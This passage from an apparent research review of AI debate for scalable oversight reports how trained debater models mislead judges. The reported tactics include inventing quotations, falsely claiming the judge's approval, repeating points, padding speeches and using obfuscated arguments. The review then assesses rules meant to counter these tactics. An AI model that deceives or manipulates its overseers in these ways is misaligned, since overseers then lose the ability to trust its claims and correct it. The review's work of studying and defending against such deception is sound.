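| Using capitals and calling a flaw catastrophic | Critic | Empty, unless it says what the flaw is |
| Claiming that the judge or opponent approves | Proposer without a critic | Fabricated |
| Inventing quotations | Critic facing a weakened judge | Fabricated |
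| Presenting a fluent solution with a wrong step | Models without an opponent | False information |
| Objecting to ambiguous wording | Critic | Sometimes accurate, rarely relevant |
| Identifying a step that the proposer skipped | Critic | Informative |

A fabricated claim is easier to refute than a vague one. The proposer can show that an invented quotation appears nowhere in its solution, and a judge that checks will then have reason to distrust the critic. A statement that the solution is hopelessly flawed gives the proposer nothing specific to refute. Fact-checking can also miss arguments that add no information, since a speech can repeat one accurate point six times and pass every check.

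The two often occur together, as when the critic put false accusations in capitals. Kenton and colleagues describe these behaviours from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, and don't estimate how many votes the critic won through each. To find out, one could rerun the judge on the trained critic's speeches, first without the emphasis and repetition, and then without the false claims. If the critic still won after the first change but not after the second, its success would have come from the false claims, and ignoring style would not have protected the judge.

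## Debate rules that limit the effect of empty persuasion

Fabricated claims and empty arguments mislead judges in different ways, so developers need to match each debate rule to the error they want to prevent. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, word limits kept the critic from taking over the debate, but a debater can still repeat itself within 100 words. Other rules mark the evidence, narrow the dispute, edit the transcript or change how the judge decides.

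### Verified quotations

In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. Each turn allowed up to 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotation. The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge could tell the story's own words from a debater's claims about it. Debates between people revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

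In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) automated the checking of quotations. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. Human judges were right in 88% of these debates and GPT-4-Turbo in 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

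GPT-4-Turbo also judged debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. This suggests that restricting rhetoric can help. But the arguments also let the wrong side lie about the story, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from arguments that added no information.

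Verifying quotations doesn't prevent selective quoting. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did, but judges were right less often in consultancies than in debates. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant that an opponent could have supplied.

Highlighting quotations does not prevent debaters from repeating them. When GPT-4 was the debater, 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. Repeated quotations are highlighted in the same way as new ones, so they look equally authoritative. Using a different colour for repeats might make judges less likely to count the same evidence twice, but nobody seems to have tested this.

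The method also depends on the judge following the labels. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes treated unverified quotations as genuine despite the instructions. Kenton and colleagues gave their judges a similar warning in 2024. Deleting false quotations before the judge reads the debate would be safer than telling the judge to ignore them.

The main drawback is that someone has to supply a source the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters might use simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. Even then, the label shows only that the evidence exists, and the judge still has to decide whether it matters.

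Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of wrong verdicts in about two dozen human debates, allowing for more than one cause per debate. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge in only 8%. The sample is small, and none of these debaters had trained against the judge for thousands of rounds. Still, the results suggest that debate rules should help the judge find the decisive argument as well as resist empty ones.

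### Narrowing the dispute to one claim

Recursive debate gives the judge much less to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large change to a computer program:

1. One debater submits the code and claims that it works.
2. The other claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
3. The first traces the function step by step to defend the value.
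4. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code.
5. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system uses a different version.

The judge then only has to check which version the system uses. If each claim depends on ten smaller ones, six rounds narrow a million claims down to one. A debater gains nothing by restating an earlier point, because the judge rules on the last claim instead of weighing the speeches.

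This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw, and a dishonest debater can make that very hard. In a simple case of the obfuscated-arguments problem, the dishonest debater falsely claims that an enormous number is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the dishonest debater splits the claim into two, that there is no factor in the lower part of that range and that there is none in the upper part. A quick test can prove that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. The honest debater therefore knows that at least one of the two claims is false, but can only guess which.

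Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by requiring an argument that the honest debater can follow in full. Their simplest protocol concerns the output of a program that runs for T steps:

1. Debater A claims that the program outputs 1 and gives its state, such as the contents of its memory, halfway through.
2. Debater B disputes either the first or the second half and asks for the state in the middle of that half.
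3. They continue until only two neighbouring states remain.
4. The judge checks whether a single step leads from one to the other.

A million steps take about 20 rounds, because each round halves the dispute. The honest debater can run the program itself, so it can always identify which half contains the error. In the main theorem, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, where T is the number of steps, while the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because it limits both the honest debater's work and the human's. The result holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

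This protocol only works if debaters can write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. In the programming example, they would have to document how and why every part of the code works. An expert who recognises a bad design from experience but can't explain why could not use the protocol.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. A judge who knows where those bits are can ignore padding everywhere else, so the padding should not crowd them out.

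### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate deals with hidden flaws by making the debater who splits up a claim also say where the opponent is wrong:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something the judge can check.

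If Alice falsely claims that an enormous number is prime, Bob can say that each of the two parts of her claim has a 50% chance of being true. To beat him, Alice has to know which probability is too low, but she can't find a factor of the number either. If neither player can locate a flaw, Bob wins. Bob also can't pad his replies with empty arguments, because he gives only probabilities.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a false argument, using about as much computation as Alice. An honest Alice can win if she can split her answer into solvable subclaims that support it stably, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, isn't stable, because lowering each step from certainty to 99% lowers the chance that they all hold to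 37%. The protocol rejects some correct arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem. An earlier version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, while the new one uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, also requires that the argument be compact and that Alice know how to answer the claims correctly.

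These rules all assume a judge who is reliable on small questions. The theorem for prover-estimator debate treats human judgement as an oracle that returns an answer whenever the protocol asks for one. Doubly-efficient debate allows random errors, but its designers leave systematic errors for future work. For example, a judge who consistently prefers technical language could still get the final claim wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

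### An attempt to train the prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players on questions about long stories. The players started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger models checked the final subclaims. The estimator received a penalty of (y − p)² for giving probability p to a subclaim, where y is 1 if the checker marked it true and 0 if not. The prover received rewards for correct answers and for finding subclaims where the estimator's probability was wrong.

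Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, its probabilities were close to 50% even though it could read the story. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it often produced subclaims with little connection to the original claim. Using models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not fix the problem.

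Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't automatically produce good behaviour through training. They argue that the cause is structural and that the models' small size can't fully explain it. Their evidence for this is weak. The prover barely changed during training, so it had little chance to respond to the incentives. The debates were also shallow, the checkers' answers were noisy, and none of the tests deliberately included a hidden flaw. Guan and Hou don't consider the results a refutation of the protocol. Irving thinks that experiments since the original debate proposal have generally been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

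### Editing the transcript

Before the judge reads the debate, an editor, probably another AI model, could remove repetition or replace the speeches with a summary. The judge would then have less to read and fewer chances to count the same point twice.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the company Hosho, provide some indirect evidence in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They asked model judges to find errors in a text by comparing it with its source. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Judges apparently don't need most of the source, but they also cope fairly well with irrelevant material, so removing it may help only modestly.

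A simpler rule might be to leave out later rounds. Khan and colleagues found that a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Rebuttals added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues but helped in training against a weakened judge, so a fixed rule against them could be a mistake.

The bigger risk is that the editor will delete evidence that matters. In the earlier case, an honest debater has two weak clues, a dishonest one has a single stronger clue, and the evidence favours the honest side by 4 to 3. If the editor mistakes the second weak clue for a paraphrase of the first and deletes it, the remaining evidence favours the dishonest side by 3 to 2, and the judge becomes 60% confident in the wrong answer.

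Summaries can mislead even when they are accurate. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, a model judge had to find errors in summaries of news articles. With a correct reference summary but no article, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it reached with neither (0.5 is chance). When the judge had the article, adding the reference summary removed most of the precision gained from the article. The judge may have treated harmless differences between the summaries as errors, since there are many acceptable ways to summarise an article.

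Debaters could also learn to exploit the editor, for instance by phrasing a new argument so that the opponent's version of it looks redundant. A safer editor would collapse repeated passages under a note such as "repeats an earlier point" and let either side object. The judge would also still see that a debater chose to repeat itself, which can be informative. But a judge who skims might not open the collapsed passage, and so miss a needed reminder.

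### Swapping the order of speakers

Developers can correct for speaking order by showing the judge the same debate twice, with the order swapped the second time, and averaging the results. This is straightforward in the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, because both sides wrote each round's speeches at the same time. When debaters take turns, the second speaker responds to the first, so a fair swap requires a new debate.

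Suppose the arguments alone would make the judge 60% likely to choose debater A, or odds of 3 to 2, and that going first triples a debater's odds. The judge would choose A 82% of the time if A went first and 33% if A went second. Averaging these two probabilities gives 58%, close to the original 60%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability gives exactly 60%.

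But if A also pads its speeches, the padding is present in both orders, so swapping doesn't remove its effect. If padding multiplies A's odds by 1.4, the corrected figure rises to 68%. Swapping therefore removes a bias that could hide or exaggerate the effect of empty arguments, but it doesn't make the judge less susceptible to them.

A verdict that changes with the order is also a useful warning that the judge may be wrong. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was generally less confident in such cases, but it sometimes stayed more than 98% confident even when it reversed its decision. Rerunning the debate exposed those errors, which checking the judge's confidence would have missed. Rerunning requires at least twice as much judging, with different people for each order if the judges are human.

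### Checklists and instructions

Telling a judge to ignore persuasive language is easy, but it didn't protect the judge in the 2026 training experiment. Requiring the judge to do something specific looks more promising. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and made the judge cite one for every error it reported, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free text. Giving the judge the exact requirements for the text reduced them by 3.59 per text. A debate judge could similarly have to name the evidence behind its verdict and say where in the transcript it first appeared, which might help it notice if it had counted a single clue, such as the boot print, twice.

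Rules about when the judge may decide might help too. Michael and colleagues examined wrong verdicts in debates and found that in a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's final reasoning. They suggest requiring one more round in either case. The extra round would give a debater more room to repeat claims, but it would also let the opponent correct a mistake the judge had just made.

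A checklist can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyzes earlier experiments in which simple oversight methods had seemed to work. Human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve. A judge who can't tell whether a claim is right needs an outside way to check it.

### When limited fact-checking makes verdicts worse

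Outside checks can backfire if the judge can make only a few. In a small experiment, a researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, then set 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the description, debated every question three times.

The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge couldn't read the description, but it could ask an "oracle", another model that had the description, whether it supported a particular assertion. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, out of 318 debates in each cell.

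| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Allowing the larger judge to ask one question raised its number of wrong verdicts from about 6 to 28. It made no mistakes in a smaller set of 39 debates where it could ask 20 questions. The smaller judge also did worst with two questions, though its increase in wrong verdicts with one question could be due to chance.

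The researcher read the debates that judges got right without questions and wrong with them, and found two main explanations. One was that the judge asked about something the honest debater had said, and the oracle wrongly indicated that it was false. This happened in about 60% of these cases with the larger judge. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention whether there was a dispute, and the oracle answered "no" instead of "not addressed". The judge then lost trust in a debater who had the facts essentially right.

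In about 80% of the cases with the smaller judge, the judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and took the oracle's confirmation as support for that debater's answer. Such a confirmation is almost uninformative, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a dishonest debater can make plenty of statements that will pass a check.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without any checks, so the questions could correct at most six verdicts but could make more than 300 correct ones wrong. The dishonest debaters were evidently not very good at lying, and a better oracle would have prevented some of the errors. The second explanation is harder to dismiss, because human judges could easily make the same mistake.

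A judge that can ask only one question should ask about the claim its verdict depends on most. Recursive debate is meant to ensure this by letting an opponent choose which claim to examine. Another option is to require the judge to write down beforehand what it would conclude from each possible answer, since a question isn't worth asking if every answer would lead to the same verdict.

### Panels of judges

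Several judges can outvote one judge's mistake if the others don't make it too. Condorcet's jury theorem is based on this idea. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem applies to judges who choose between two answers, are equally accurate, are right more often than not, and vote independently. Under those conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision.

In the table below, each judge is right in 70% of debates. In the middle column, the judges' mistakes are independent. In the last column, jargon fools every judge in 20% of debates, and in the other 80%, each judge independently has a 12.5% chance of being wrong.

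| Judges | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 80.0% |

Voting removes nearly all the judges' independent mistakes but none of the mistakes they share. In the last column, adding judges can't raise accuracy above 80%, because all the judges give the same wrong answer in the other 20% of debates.

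Agreement among the judges also becomes less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for independent judges who are each right with probability p. If the majority wins by d votes, it is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

With p = 0.7, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time and a 9–0 majority 99.95% of the time. In the example with shared mistakes, a 9–0 majority is right only 55% of the time, because the judges are unanimous whenever jargon fools them.

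*SLMJury* (2026) includes a formula that covers cases between these extremes. For K judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

With ρ = 0 this is 1/K, so every judge counts in full. With ρ = 0.44, nine judges have the same variance as two independent ones, which is roughly what *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found for a real panel of models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives shared training data, model families and later training as reasons model judges' errors may be correlated.

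Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of three votes from GPT-4-Turbo reduced its errors in judging debates by 19%, and that further votes didn't help. The first few votes probably removed random errors, leaving the ones that the model made consistently. In consultancies, voting slightly lowered accuracy.

Majority voting can make empty persuasion more effective. Suppose two debaters are evenly matched, and a device such as jargon raises each judge's chance of choosing the side that uses it from 50% to 58.6%, the estimated effect in the detective-story debates. If nine judges vote independently, that side wins the majority 70% of the time. A debater trained on majority verdicts therefore has a stronger incentive to use the device. Rewarding debaters with their share of the votes would avoid this, since the average share stays at 58.6%.

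Human judges make systematic errors, and debaters can exploit these by steering the argument towards them. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy. He warns that juries can amplify errors that the jurors share, though they help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds should therefore help more than adding similar ones. It won't help against biases that nearly everyone has, and being swayed by repetition may be one of them.

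Irving suggested another approach in a 2025 post for UK AISI. It doesn't require anyone to know where the judge's errors are. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument holds up whichever answers Bob replaces. An argument that depends on one judgement will fail if Bob can replace that judgement, while one with many separate sources of support may succeed.

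It is hard to decide which questions the fraction refers to. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions that people normally face but most of the strange ones that trained debaters lead it to. Raising ε protects against more errors but also rejects more good arguments. One suggestion in the post's discussion is to raise ε until debate stops being useful, then lower it a little. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes adding models of known cognitive biases to adversarial training, which might show where human judges are likely to go wrong. Neither proposal has experimental results yet.

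### Matching remedies to causes

The table shows how strong the evidence is that each remedy works against four causes of error. Misplaced association means reacting to a feature, such as jargon, that would be informative in another setting. "Theory only" means proofs or calculations support the remedy, but it has no successful test in debates. Order swapping scores poorly here because it corrects a different problem.

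| Remedy | Missed messages | Crowding out | Double counting | Misplaced association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified quotations | Untested | Untested | No help unless repeats carry a label | Moderate, but some of the benefit comes from preventing lies |
| Recursive, doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate | Theory only | Theory only | Theory only | Little help if the judge misjudges the final claim |
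| Removing or folding away repeats | May do harm by hiding reminders | Weak, from tests outside debate | Plausible but untested | No help expected |
| Swapping speaking order | Weak, and only if position causes the omission | No help expected | No help expected | No help expected |
| Specific checklists | Plausible but untested | Untested | Weak, from a hint in number-estimation tasks | Weak, and simple warnings often fail |
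| A few outside fact-checks | Untested | Untested | No help expected | Can do harm when the checked fact is irrelevant |
| Panels of judges | Moderate for random errors, whatever their cause | Theory only, if judges lose different passages | No help if judges share the error | Can amplify a shared bias |
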